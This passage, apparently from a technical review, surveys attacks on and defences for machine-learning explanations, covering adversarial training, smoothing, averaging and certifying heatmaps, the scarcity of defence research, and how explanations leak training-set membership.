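The explainer is Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a network's internal image features and the gradients with respect to them. Earlier work often used guide maps drawn by people. To avoid that expense, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image, reasoning that contrast often follows the outlines of objects. The copy is a crude guide because it marks bright areas as important, so it would steer the model away from a black dog in snow. Maps drawn by people worked better, and with them a model's accuracy on one unfamiliar collection of photographs rose from 39% to 45%.

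The method made predictions much more robust. On LabelMe, one of eight image collections in the tests, accuracy under attack was 56%, compared with 7% for the best rival, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed close to the best. Training took about 16% longer, though Chen and colleagues don't say which method they compared it with.

The guidance term contributed little to that robustness. Without it, accuracy under attack was the same on LabelMe and slightly higher on several other collections. Its effect on the explanations was mixed. One faithfulness test removes the highlighted pixels and measures how much the model's confidence drops. Guidance made the drop larger on four collections and smaller on the other four.

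There is also little evidence that the explanations withstand attack. During training, the method chooses x′ to cause a wrong label, not to change the explanation as much as possible. Chen and colleagues show the trained models' heatmaps before and after an attack for only three photographs. In these, their model's heatmap stayed on the dog, while the rival models' heatmaps scattered.

### Robust training and membership leakage

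Adversarial training can also harm privacy. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that training models for robust predictions can make membership inference easier. One likely reason is that this training keeps the model's output steady around every training record but not necessarily around records outside the training set, and an attacker can look for the difference.

Methods that include adversarial training, such as explanation-guided training and the combined version of *Robust Attribution Regularization*, might carry the same risk. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Mehrpanah and colleagues measured membership leakage, so their methods' effect on privacy is unknown.

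Srinivas and colleagues found a difference between training and test images that an attacker might use. In an ordinary network, the gradient of the loss was on average more than ten times as large for test images as for training images. Their low-curvature networks widened this gap, from a relative difference of about 12 to about 20. Normalised curvature was nearly the same for both groups, so the groups differ mainly in the size of their gradients, not in how quickly the gradients turn. Someone who saw the raw gradients could perhaps recognise training records by their small gradients, but scaling every explanation to the same length would hide that clue. Srinivas and colleagues treated the gap as a sign of overfitting and didn't test whether it could be used in a membership attack.

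## Smoothing, averaging and certifying explanations

A bank can keep its trained model and change only how it computes explanations. The original model still makes every prediction, so accuracy doesn't suffer. As with robust training, a dishonest bank can leave the defence out.

### Smoothing

In the max(x₁, x₂) example, the explanation flips because the two inputs lie on opposite sides of a kink. Dombrowski and colleagues round off such kinks in the explainer. The ReLU network makes the prediction, and a copy with the same weights but softplus in place of ReLU supplies the explanation. For max(x₁, x₂), the copy computes

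f(x₁, x₂) = (1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂))

The gradient of (1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂)), a smooth version of max(x₁, x₂), gives the first feature a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−β(x₁ − x₂))) and the second feature the rest. When the input moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the first feature's weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005 at β = 1,000, but only from 0.525 to 0.475 at β = 10.

The features still swap ranks, so a reader who sees only the top reason sees the same flip as before. Smoothing also works only against changes that are small compared with 1/β. If an attacker could move the input from (1.10, 0.90) to (0.90, 1.10), the first feature's weight would fall from 0.88 to 0.12 even at β = 10.

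The smoothed explanation no longer describes the original function exactly. At (1.00, 0.99), a slight change in x₂ has no effect on max(x₁, x₂), yet the smoothed explanation gives x₂ a weight of 0.475. The smoothed function also outputs 1.06 instead of 1.00. The error shrinks with distance from the kink. At (1.50, 0.50), x₁ has a weight of 0.99995 even at β = 10. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, object that using one network to classify and another to explain "defeats the purpose of the explanation".

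SmoothGrad keeps the original network and averages its gradient over N noisy copies of the input:

e(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is random noise, usually drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1, x₁ is the larger feature in 52.8% of noisy copies of (1.00, 0.99) and in 47.2% of noisy copies of (0.99, 1.00). The gradient is (1, 0) whenever x₁ is larger, so the first feature's weight falls from 0.528 to 0.472, much as it does with softplus at β = 10.

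The two methods agree because the gradient of a ReLU unit is a step from 0 to 1, and averaging over noise turns that step into a gradual slope. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a network with a single layer, noise from the logistic distribution (a bell curve close to the normal) gives exactly the gradient of the softplus version. A smaller β corresponds to more noise. They have no proof for deeper networks, but found that the two methods produced similar-looking maps.

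Softplus smoothing takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy of the input, and typically uses 10 to 50 copies. Even with 50 copies, the first feature's weight in the example has a sampling error of about 0.07, so two runs on the same input could easily differ by more than the two inputs do. But SmoothGrad can average the output of any explainer, while softplus smoothing requires access to the network's internals.

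In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, lowering β to around 1 restored the original explanations of manipulated images for all six explainers. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. The researchers also attacked the smoothed explanations directly, as an attacker who knew about the defence could. Both methods were still much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed explainers, and about equally so. But the inventors of a defence have little incentive to break it, so this is weaker evidence than an independent attack would be.

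### Averaging several explainers

Rieger and Hansen average different explainers on the same input instead of one explainer on many inputs. They scale each heatmap so that its scores add up to 1, then take the mean. If a true explanation exists, the squared errors obey

average error of the explainers = error of their mean + average squared distance of the explainers from their mean

The mean is therefore at least as accurate as the typical explainer, although the best single explainer may be more accurate. The formula doesn't cover attacks, but averaging may help defend against them because an image altered to fool one explainer often fails to fool another. For most of 100 test images, an attack on guided backpropagation had less effect on the image's LRP map.

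An attacker who knows the exact mixture can attack the mean. Rieger and Hansen tested two such attacks on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. The first was meant to make an image's explanation match another image's. The table shows how much it increased the explanation's correlation with that target and its overlap with the target's top 10% of pixels. The second was meant to remove all importance from a central square covering a quarter of the image, and the last column shows how much importance remained there.

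| Explainer | Gain in correlation | Gain in overlap | Importance left in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 4% |
| Mean of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 14% |

The mean did best on every measure, but the attacker still erased 86% of the importance in the square. The comparison may also overstate the mean's robustness. In the first test, the attack on it changed the images only about half as much as the attack on the input gradient, and at most a quarter as much as the other attacks, so a more persistent attacker might have done better.

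Averaging explainers can't remove a weakness they share. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, the mean attribution to the first feature across the input gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP is 0.835 at the first input but only 0.165 at the second.

The mean can be a better explanation even without an attacker. In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) removed parts of images in order of importance and measured how fast the networks' outputs fell. The mean scored higher than each individual explainer on four of five ImageNet networks and tied with guided backpropagation on the fifth. This mean combined five explainers, so the result may not apply to the three-explainer version in the attack tests.

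### Testing scores against noise

An average is sensitive to a few extreme values. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, use the median instead. Their method, MeTFA (median test for feature attribution), adds random noise to the input, explains each noisy copy, and examines each feature's scores separately. It produces two kinds of map:

- The **significance map** marks features as important, unimportant or undecided. If a feature's median score were no higher than a threshold h, each noisy copy would have at most a 50% chance of a score above h. Nine or more of ten copies would then exceed it only about 1% of the time. MeTFA therefore calls the feature important if at least nine do.
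- The **smoothed map** discards the extreme scores and averages the rest. With ten copies and 95% confidence, Gan and colleagues' formula drops the lowest score and the two highest.

With many copies, the smoothed score approaches the median, which isn't always an advantage over SmoothGrad. In the max(x₁, x₂) example with σ = 0.1, the first feature has a gradient of 1 in 52.8% of noisy copies of the first input, so its median is 1. At the second input the share is 47.2%, so the median drops to 0. The significance map handles this case better because, with ten copies, it would almost always mark both features as undecided.

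On real images, MeTFA made gradient explanations up to 11% steadier than SmoothGrad under random noise. Gan and colleagues also tested it against attackers who tried to make the explanation match a chosen target. The table shows the average difference per pixel between the explanation and the target over 100 ImageNet images, so a higher number means a better defence. CAM is a forerunner of Grad-CAM, and MASK searches for a small region that matters most to the prediction.

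| Explainer | No defence | MeTFA, attacker unaware | MeTFA, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

An attacker who knew about the defence undid more than half of its benefit for CAM, but hardly any for LRP. For MASK, the defence had little benefit in the first place. The attacker had to make both the ordinary and the MeTFA explanation match the target, and might have come closer by concentrating on the MeTFA explanation. The distances show that readers wouldn't have seen the attacker's explanation, but not whether they would have seen the correct one.

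MeTFA's statistical guarantee covers random noise, not the worst change an attacker could find. It also applies to each feature separately, so with a 5% error rate and about 50,000 pixels, the intervals for up to 2,500 pixels could miss the true median.

### Certifying a ranking

A defence that withstands one attack may fail against another. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the explanation by more than a stated amount, whatever method the attacker uses.

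For a ReLU network, Lee and colleagues calculate the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) from x to the edge of the linear region containing x. Any smaller change to x leaves the gradient exactly the same. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, the edge is 0.0071 away from (1.00, 0.99).

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, certify smoothed explanations instead, which works for any type of classifier. Suppose an explainer's scores lie between 0 and 1, and sᵢ is feature i's average score under normal noise with standard deviation σ. Let Φ⁻¹(s) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share s of the curve below it. Moving the input by a distance ρ can change Φ⁻¹(sᵢ) by at most ρ/σ. Feature i therefore stays ahead of feature j if

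Φ⁻¹(sᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(sⱼ) ≥ 2ρ/σ

The factor of 2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. In the example with σ = 0.1, the scores are 0.528 and 0.472, and the left side is 0.141. The first feature is therefore guaranteed to stay in first place for any change up to 0.0071, which is exactly the distance to the point where the features tie. The attack from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) is a change of 0.014, so the certificate doesn't rule it out.

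The same comparison gives a certificate for the top-k overlap. Suppose the first 800 features are certain to stay ahead of everything from place 1,200 down. Then at least 800 of the original top 1,000 features must stay in the top 1,000. To push out more than 200, an attacker would need at least 201 newcomers. Only 200 features are in places 1,001 to 1,200, so at least one newcomer would have to come from below place 1,200. The first 800 features would all still outrank that newcomer, so they would also be in the top 1,000, leaving room for at most 200 newcomers.

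In practice, Levine and colleagues must estimate the average scores from a limited number of noisy copies. With the usual 50 copies, the possible error for an ImageNet image is 0.395 per score, so a certificate requires a gap of at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies, the possible error shrinks to 0.031. Even then, ordinary SmoothGrad produced no useful certificate, so they changed the explainer to set the largest scores for each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. This version produced useful certificates in a test on 64 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, for changes of up to 0.03 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

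An explanation can be robust in practice even if its certificate is weak. On CIFAR-10, a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients resisted actual attacks about as well as a slightly relaxed form of Levine and colleagues' method, but its best certificate on ImageNet guaranteed only 0.02% of the top features.

### Certifying each pixel

An overlap of 80% doesn't show which pixels a reader can trust. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify pixels one at a time:

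1. **Sparsify the map.** The user chooses a percentage K. The method replaces the explainer's scores with 1 for the top K% of pixels and 0 for the others.
2. **Add noise.** It makes 100 copies of the image with normal noise (σ = 0.15) and computes a sparsified map for each.
3. **Vote.** For each pixel, it counts how many of the maps contain a 1 and how many a 0.
4. **Certify or abstain.** If the count shows, with 99.9% confidence, that more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies would give the pixel the same value, the method certifies that value. Otherwise it abstains.

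With the default τ = 0.75, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10

By the same rule, a change of length R can lower Φ⁻¹ of the pixel's share by at most R/σ, or 0.67. A share that starts above 75% therefore stays above 50%, so the majority can't flip. In the max(x₁, x₂) example with σ = 0.1, the vote would split about 53 to 47, and the method would abstain.

Raising τ gives a larger radius but requires more copies. At τ = 0.95, no explainer had any certified pixels. Even a unanimous vote from 100 copies is not enough, because a pixel with a true share of 95% would get a unanimous vote 0.6% of the time, and the method allows only 0.1%.

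Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on five ImageNet models, using 100 images. When they computed the maps for the input pixels, RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the largest certified share, followed by LRP. The share was close to zero for the other methods that pass gradients or scores backwards, including integrated gradients. Larger radii of 0.17 and 0.22 reduced the certified share for most explainers. But RISE runs the model on 6,000 masked images for each explanation, so certifying one image takes 600,000 runs.

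Noise-based certificates apply to the smoothed, sparsified map, so the bank has to show its customers that map rather than the original explanation. The certificates are still useful if the image has already been tampered with. Someone who has only the tampered image x′ can certify the map around x′, and if the original image x lies within the radius, the certified pixels have the same values in the maps of both images.

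### Certifying a range of inputs and models

In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) certify explanations without sampling. They give every input feature a range, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could then take. They then work backwards through the network in the same way to get a range for each entry of the gradient. If no gradient within these ranges is close enough to the attacker's target, no attack can succeed. The calculation takes about as long as four forward passes, and the result is certain instead of highly probable.

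In the max(x₁, x₂) example at (1.00, 0.99), ε = 0.004 keeps x₁ − x₂ between 0.002 and 0.018. The first feature is always larger, so the gradient must be (1, 0). With ε = 0.006, the difference could be negative, so each gradient entry gets the range 0 to 1. These ranges also allow (0, 0) and (1, 1), which cannot occur. This slack builds up from layer to layer and can make the ranges too wide to certify anything.

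Wicker and colleagues therefore found useful certificates only in networks that they had trained to keep the ranges narrow, so in practice the method requires changing how the model is trained. A chest X-ray classifier with ordinary training resisted attacks well but could not be certified. The special training lowered accuracy by 3% on those X-rays and 5% on photographs of skin conditions. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell by about two percentage points for every 0.01 added to ε in training. Accuracy did not fall on two financial datasets, where the attacker tried to push gender into the top five features.

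The training makes the model closer to linear around each input and, in the extreme, produces a linear model. On handwritten digits, this was enough to certify that, for some simple networks, no possible image could move the explanation into a corner of the picture.

The same calculation covers small changes to the model if each weight is given a range of values. In the medical tests, each weight could change by up to 2.5% of its value.

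### What a certificate doesn't cover

The perturbation sizes in these certificates are hard to compare, because Wicker and colleagues limit the change to each pixel value separately, while the other two methods limit the total distance from the original image. The table converts each limit into an equal change to every colour value in the image, in brightness levels out of 255.

| Method | Images | Certified size | Equal change to every value | Cost per image |
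|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.03 in total | 0.02 levels | 8,192 gradients |
| Anani and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.10 in total | 0.07 levels | 100 explanations |
| Wicker and colleagues | Skin photographs, 28 × 28 pixels | 0.025 per value | 6.4 levels | about 4 forward passes |

If Ghorbani and colleagues' attack changed every value in an ImageNet photograph by the full 8 levels, the total distance would be about 12, more than 100 times Anani and colleagues' default radius. The certificates for large photographs therefore don't rule out the attacks that prompted this research. Wicker and colleagues certify explanations against changes much closer to that size, but for very small images and specially trained networks.

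A certificate for one kind of change may not cover another. A total distance of 0.10 lets an attacker change a single value by 25 levels, which is outside Wicker and colleagues' limit. Their limit allows small changes to every value, which can add up to far more than 0.10. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can exceed both limits, even though a person would barely notice. According to Anani and colleagues, Liu and colleagues have extended the top-k certificate to other measures of distance.

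A certificate also does not show that the explanation is faithful. Anani and colleagues computed some maps at the network's last layer and enlarged them to the size of the image. For these maps, the input gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest shares of certified pixels on ResNet-18, because they produced almost the same grid pattern whatever the image. To check whether the certified pixels were in the right place, the researchers joined four photographs of different classes into a square and explained one class. The two methods did no better than chance at picking out the correct photograph.

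## Why few defences exist for explanations

Baniecki and Biecek's 2023 survey lists almost as many defence papers as attack papers, but most of the defences respond to the same few attacks. The survey tabulates 25 attack papers and 21 defence papers. Excluding two attack papers about finding training records and one defence paper that is a user study leaves 23 papers on manipulating explanations and 20 on preventing it. The table sorts these papers by kind of attack, using the one or two attacks that Baniecki and Biecek name for most of the defences.

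| Kind of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to the input | 9 | 11 |
| Model retrained to mislead | 4 | 3 |
| Disguised or substitute model | 2 | 5 |
| Poisoned data | 5 | 0 |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 0 |
| Misleading summary of the whole model | 1 | 1 |

Two defences appear in two rows of the table, and three papers, including the user study, have no matching attack. Sixteen of the 21 defences respond to just three attack papers, by Ghorbani and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues, and Slack and colleagues (on LIME and SHAP). Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against attacks on explanations of language models, or on concept-based explainers, which measure how much a prediction depends on a human idea such as stripes. Five attack papers cover global explanations, which describe a whole model, but only two defence papers do.

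The shortage is much greater relative to work on predictions, and Noppel and Wressnegger call defences for explanations "scarce" by that comparison. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI can break published defences. Its automated search found just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples, including 1,652 that might propose defences. A manual check kept 211 that were certainly defences, had public code and differed from one another. Even this strict selection is ten times as long as Baniecki and Biecek's list.

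The ratio of attacks to defences in research on explanations is close to the ratio in AI security generally. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Baniecki and Biecek's counts for explanations, 23 attacks and 20 defences, give 1.15 to 1. One of the 16 reviews, by Noppel and Wressnegger, cites more papers on defences (68) than on attacks (50), but they deliberately drew on defences for predictions because they found so few for explanations.

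### Is the gap closing?

Recent evidence is incomplete. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists ten papers on resistance to attack, all focused on feature attributions and the newest from 2023. Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), describes defences as scarce, but that sentence comes from the 2024 review on which its chapter is based.

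The thesis adds one defence, a form of adversarial training that includes attacks on the explanation. It also adds a two-part attack, in which the attacker poisons the training data to plant a trigger that changes the prediction, then makes a separate change to each input so that the explanation looks normal.

The number of defences is growing. Other recent ones include Anani and colleagues' certificates, Chen and colleagues' guided training and Mehrpanah and colleagues' large learning rate. All three protect against changes to the input, and their developers tested them on images. None deals with poisoned data or triggers, and none fills an empty row in the table. Meanwhile, attackers now also target image-text models, music detectors and heart recordings, and Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, study attacks on explanations in cybersecurity.

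### Difficulties with building and testing defences

Researchers describe many obstacles, but they rarely claim that a particular one caused the shortage. That link is mostly an inference.

One obstacle is that the correct explanation is seldom known. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog, a defence for predictions has worked if the model still labels it a dog. For explanations, researchers usually compare the explanation after the attack with the one before, which may itself be wrong. There is also no "ground truth" for how robust an explanation is, and this adds to the uncertainty of robustness estimates, according to *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024). Chen and colleagues found that earlier methods either kept explanations stable or matched them to regions marked in advance, but seldom did both.

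Noppel points out that there are also far more possible explanations than labels, so it is harder to decide which differences count as a successful attack. All this makes a defence hard to judge, but researchers can still build one. Most of the methods in Baniecki and Biecek's table work without a known correct explanation.

Researchers also disagree about what "robust" means, and Noppel and Wressnegger consider a common definition necessary for progress. They also say that proofs for one explainer often don't apply to another, which hinders research. Much of the theory concerns the raw gradient, but a common type of gradient heatmap ignores the signs and keeps only one number per pixel. Many proofs also require an explainer's scores to add up to the change in the model's output, and developers often don't state whether their explainers meet such requirements. A model makes one prediction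 for each input, but a bank using it can choose from dozens of explainers, and a proof may cover only one.

Computing effort is another stated obstacle. Training a model to resist explanation attacks often requires second derivatives, and Noppel and Wressnegger call the effort a major disadvantage. This probably held back robust training for large networks, although methods that need less computation now exist. It can't explain the lack of defences against poisoned data, because an auditor doesn't need second derivatives to check the reference applicants that a bank supplies to SHAP.

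Baniecki and Biecek also call for shared software and benchmarks. They found that existing security packages did not include attacks on explanations, and that 8 of 11 attack studies on images used ImageNet. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues say in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* that there is no standard way to compare two explanations.

The lack of a standard benchmark is a weak reason for the small number of defences for explanations, but a better reason why nobody knows which of them work. Rajhans and Khawarev recount how AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, exposed inflated claims of robustness in research on predictions. People had published those defences without AutoAttack, so the lack of a benchmark had not stopped them. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) shows how limited the tests of defences for explanations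 can be. Its developers tried an attack on their phishing detector's explanations, but left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

### Incentives and timing

Zhang blames incentives for AI security research producing more attacks than defences. An attack paper needs to break only one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. In Zhang's sample, security conferences and journals had published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, while AI venues had published 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers. These counts fit Zhang's argument but don't prove it, and Zhang notes that companies may keep their defences secret. Incentives that apply to all of AI security also can't account for why researchers have done so much less work on explanations than on predictions.

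Some of the gaps may exist because the attacks are newer. The three attack papers that attracted most of the defences date from 2017 to 2019, while six of the seven on poisoned data and triggers appeared in 2021 or later. This is an inference from the dates, and at least one attack does not fit it. The attack that used a sticker as a trigger dates from 2019, and Baniecki and Biecek still found no clear defence four years later.

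### Relying on defences for predictions

Researchers may also have felt less need for separate defences because they expected robust predictions to bring robust explanations. This is again an inference, but experiments have tested whether the expectation holds. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, adversarial training, which targets predictions, brought most of the improvement in explanations for flower photographs but little of it for pictures of clothing.

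*Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) compares image classifiers whose predictions are about equally robust and finds that their explanations differ in robustness. In one test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, making the explanations more robust lowered accuracy on ordinary images but left accuracy under attack unchanged. A repeat of the experiment with another kind of adversarial training led to the same conclusion. Protecting predictions can therefore help protect explanations, but does not guarantee it.

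Noppel and Wressnegger expect some other defences for predictions to work for explanations too. One cleans altered images with a generative model, and another removes triggers by alternately deleting parts of a network and retraining it. When they wrote, they knew of no tests of either defence against explanation attacks, and no work on checking training data for such attacks.

Some defences for predictions depend on explanations. Februus, for example, uses Grad-CAM heatmaps to find a trigger in an image. If an attacker can make the heatmap highlight something else, Februus will search the wrong part of the image. Leaving explanations undefended can therefore make predictions vulnerable too.

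### Would anyone attack an explanation?

Doubts about whether the threat is realistic may have reduced interest in defences. A sceptic might ask why someone who can alter a medical scan would change the heatmap instead of the diagnosis. The effect of such doubts is also an inference, since the main surveys treat the threat as real.

Whether an attacker targets a model's explanations or its decisions depends on what the attacker wants. A bank that hides discrimination from an auditor wants to keep its decisions and change only the reasons it gives. In a hospital, other tests might contradict a false diagnosis, but a false heatmap attached to a correct diagnosis could go unnoticed and misdirect a biopsy. Repetto and colleagues warn that an attacker could also make a model that relies on irrelevant features look medically sound. Pesce and colleagues argue that attacks on explanations could be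 more dangerous than ordinary attacks in some situations.

False explanations can mislead people. Baniecki and Biecek describe an experiment by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 crowdworkers judged whether a model had classified film reviews correctly. The workers gave 3,500 answers in total, and manipulated explanations deceived many of the workers. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed people misleading summaries of a model for bail decisions. Trust fell when race or gender appeared in the summary and rose when features relevant to bail appeared important. In both studies the researchers supplied the false explanations, so the results are little evidence of how often a real attacker would try this.

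Real cases are harder to assess, since all the attacks in Baniecki and Biecek's table come from research papers. Baniecki and Biecek suggest creating a public record of harm and near misses involving explanations, modelled on the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems. Such a record might still miss many cases, because a victim who receives the expected prediction has little reason to suspect the explanation.

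More robust explanations would be useful even if attacks were rare. Repetto and colleagues tested ten explainers on eight networks and three medical image datasets. Besides deliberate attacks, they tried JPEG compression, reduced contrast and speckle noise, all of which can occur in ordinary medical images. The explanations often changed even when the alterations to the image were imperceptible. Some explainers clearly resisted attacks better than others, but none was best against ordinary noise. Some kept the highlighted area in the right place, while others preserved the scores of individual pixels.

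### The shortage of privacy defences

There is also little research on preventing explanations from leaking private data. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) found that the subject had received "little attention". Its search up to March 2024 found a total of nearly 50 papers on attacks or defences.

In the 2026 review by Oksuz and colleagues, 13 of the 25 attack studies try to find or reconstruct people's records, and the other 12 only try to copy the model. The review lists 12 relevant defences, seven of which change the explanation or the explainer:

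| What the defence protects | Number |
|---|---|
| The model, from copying | 3 |
| Training or reference records | 2 |
| Query records | 1 |
| Something else (tested against a different kind of attack) | 1 |

The other five are general measures such as private training and limits on queries. Oksuz and colleagues designed their search to find attacks, so they may have missed some defences. Still, only one method on the list alters explanations to protect the person whose case is being explained.

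Defences for privacy and robustness are scarce for several of the same reasons. Oksuz and colleagues also call for a shared benchmark, and found that most studies used tabular data or images. Defences for predictions can again leave explanations exposed. MemGuard, for instance, disguises whether a record was in the training data by altering the model's confidence scores, but leaves the accompanying explanation unchanged. The incentives that Zhang describes apply here too. One review of attacks that infer private data cites 45 attack papers and only six defence papers, although a survey of defences against membership inference cites 17 attack papers and 54 defence papers.

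Other causes of the shortage don't apply to privacy. Privacy researchers know which records were in the training set, so they can compare a reconstructed record with the original. They can also add noise to an explanation or restrict who sees it without computing second derivatives. The threat is easier to believe too, because personal data are valuable to thieves. Oksuz and colleagues review tests in which Luo and colleagues reconstructed private inputs from explanations produced by commercial Google, Microsoft and IBM services.

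Differential privacy limits the influence of any single training record, but Oksuz and colleagues point out that researchers still need an equivalent definition for the record being explained. Simply extending differential privacy to that record wouldn't work, because the bank would have to give almost the same explanation whatever the applicant's income and debts were, which would tell her nothing about her own case.

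It is also hard to know what needs protecting. Because many studies don't isolate the marginal leakage, a developer can't tell whether to alter the explanation or the prediction. The attacker may also get hold of an explanation in any of five ways:

- request it from the service;
- compute a substitute from the model's predictions;
- obtain an explanation meant for someone else;
- use an insider's access to the model or training data;
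- download a published global surrogate.

Oksuz and colleagues found no single defence that covers all five. Withholding explanations doesn't stop an attacker who can compute a substitute, and limiting queries doesn't help an applicant whose explanation letter has been stolen. Her protection depends on encryption, restricted access and prompt deletion, which Oksuz and colleagues describe as standard security controls rather than new explanation algorithms. Researchers have little reason to write papers about a bank that applies such controls well, so the number of published defences may understate how much protection is already in use.

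## How explanations reveal who was in the training data

A model usually behaves a little differently on its training records than on other people's data. Attackers can detect the difference through the size of an explanation's scores, the distance to a counterfactual, or the speed at which the model's confidence falls when they disturb important features. But predictions often reveal the same difference, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the explanation caused the leak. Oksuz and colleagues isolate the explanation's share by calculating the marginal leakage:

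Δ = M(f(x), e(x), K, Q) − M(f(x), K, Q)

M is the attacker's success on some measure, such as the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries. K, Q and the attack method must be the same in both terms.

### The size of the scores

Shokri and colleagues flag x as a training record if the variance of its explanation is below a threshold τ:

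Σᵢ (eᵢ(x) − ē)² ≤ τ

where ē is the average score. Training makes the model more confident about its training records, which pushes the decision boundary (where the predicted class changes) away from them. Far from the boundary, small changes to the input barely affect the prediction, so the gradients are small.

Suppose a model predicts that a borrower will repay with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀx)). Its gradient with respect to the input x is p(1 − p)w. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 for a past borrower with p = 0.99 and 0.21 for a new applicant with p = 0.70. The new applicant's gradient scores are therefore about 21 times as large, and their variance is about 450 times as large.

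In this model, the weights w are the same for everyone, so p alone determines the variance. An attacker who already sees p therefore gains nothing from the explanation. But if the bank returns only "yes" or "no" with the explanation, the variance reveals how confident the model was. This account fits Shokri and colleagues' experiments, in which attacks that combined the explanation, the prediction and the loss did no better than attacks that used only the most informative of them. They found no evidence that an explanation helps an attacker who already knows the loss, although computing the loss requires the correct label.

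To choose the threshold τ, the attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target model, on similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can see which threshold best separates those records from others. A threshold chosen with three shadow models gave nearly the same accuracy as the best possible one. The table shows where the attack on gradients worked.

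| Data | Features | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | worked |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | worked |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | failed |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | failed |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | failed |
| Adult (census records) | 104 | 85% | 85% | failed |

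The Hospital and Adult models had hardly overfitted. They were about as accurate on new data as on training data, and even attacks that used the loss failed on them. The image models had overfitted badly, but gradient variance differs so much between images that a single threshold doesn't work for identifying which ones were in the training data.

The link between gradient size and membership also depends on the number of features. In tests on artificial data, there was almost no link with 100 features or fewer. It appeared between about 1,000 and 10,000 features and then weakened. With few features, the records fill the space densely, and training records are as likely as others to lie near the boundary.

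Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation also leaked membership, though somewhat less than the input gradient did. Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspected that such methods are safe because they query the model with unrealistic inputs, where its behaviour reveals little about the training data. But the LIME test was small, and in the same test the gradient attack also failed on the Purchase data.

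*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) presents VAR-LRT and L1/L2-LRT, two stronger attacks on image models. They use the variance or overall size of the scores in a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how likely the observed value would be if the image was in the training data and if it was not. A test specific to each image can handle the differences between images that defeated a single threshold. For example, a variance of 4 is strong evidence of membership if the same image usually gives 9 in models trained without it.

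The tests covered five vision transformers, five datasets and four explainers. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on new images. The attacks identified those images significantly better than earlier explanation-based attacks did, especially at low false-positive rates. The comparison doesn't measure how much extra information explanations leak, because the earlier attacks also used explanations.

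### The distance to the counterfactual

If training pushes the decision boundary away from a record, the record's nearest counterfactual should also be farther away. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2023) uses this distance to infer whether a record was in the training data. The attacker requests a counterfactual for the record and compares its distance with the distances from shadow models trained without that record.

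The loan applicant's counterfactual, in which she earns £15,000 more, was at a distance of 1.5. Suppose that shadow models trained without her record give an average distance of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the distances follow a bell curve, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate flags her when her distance exceeds 1.2 + 2.33 × 0.1 = 1.43. Her distance is above this threshold, so the attacker concludes that the bank trained its model on her record.

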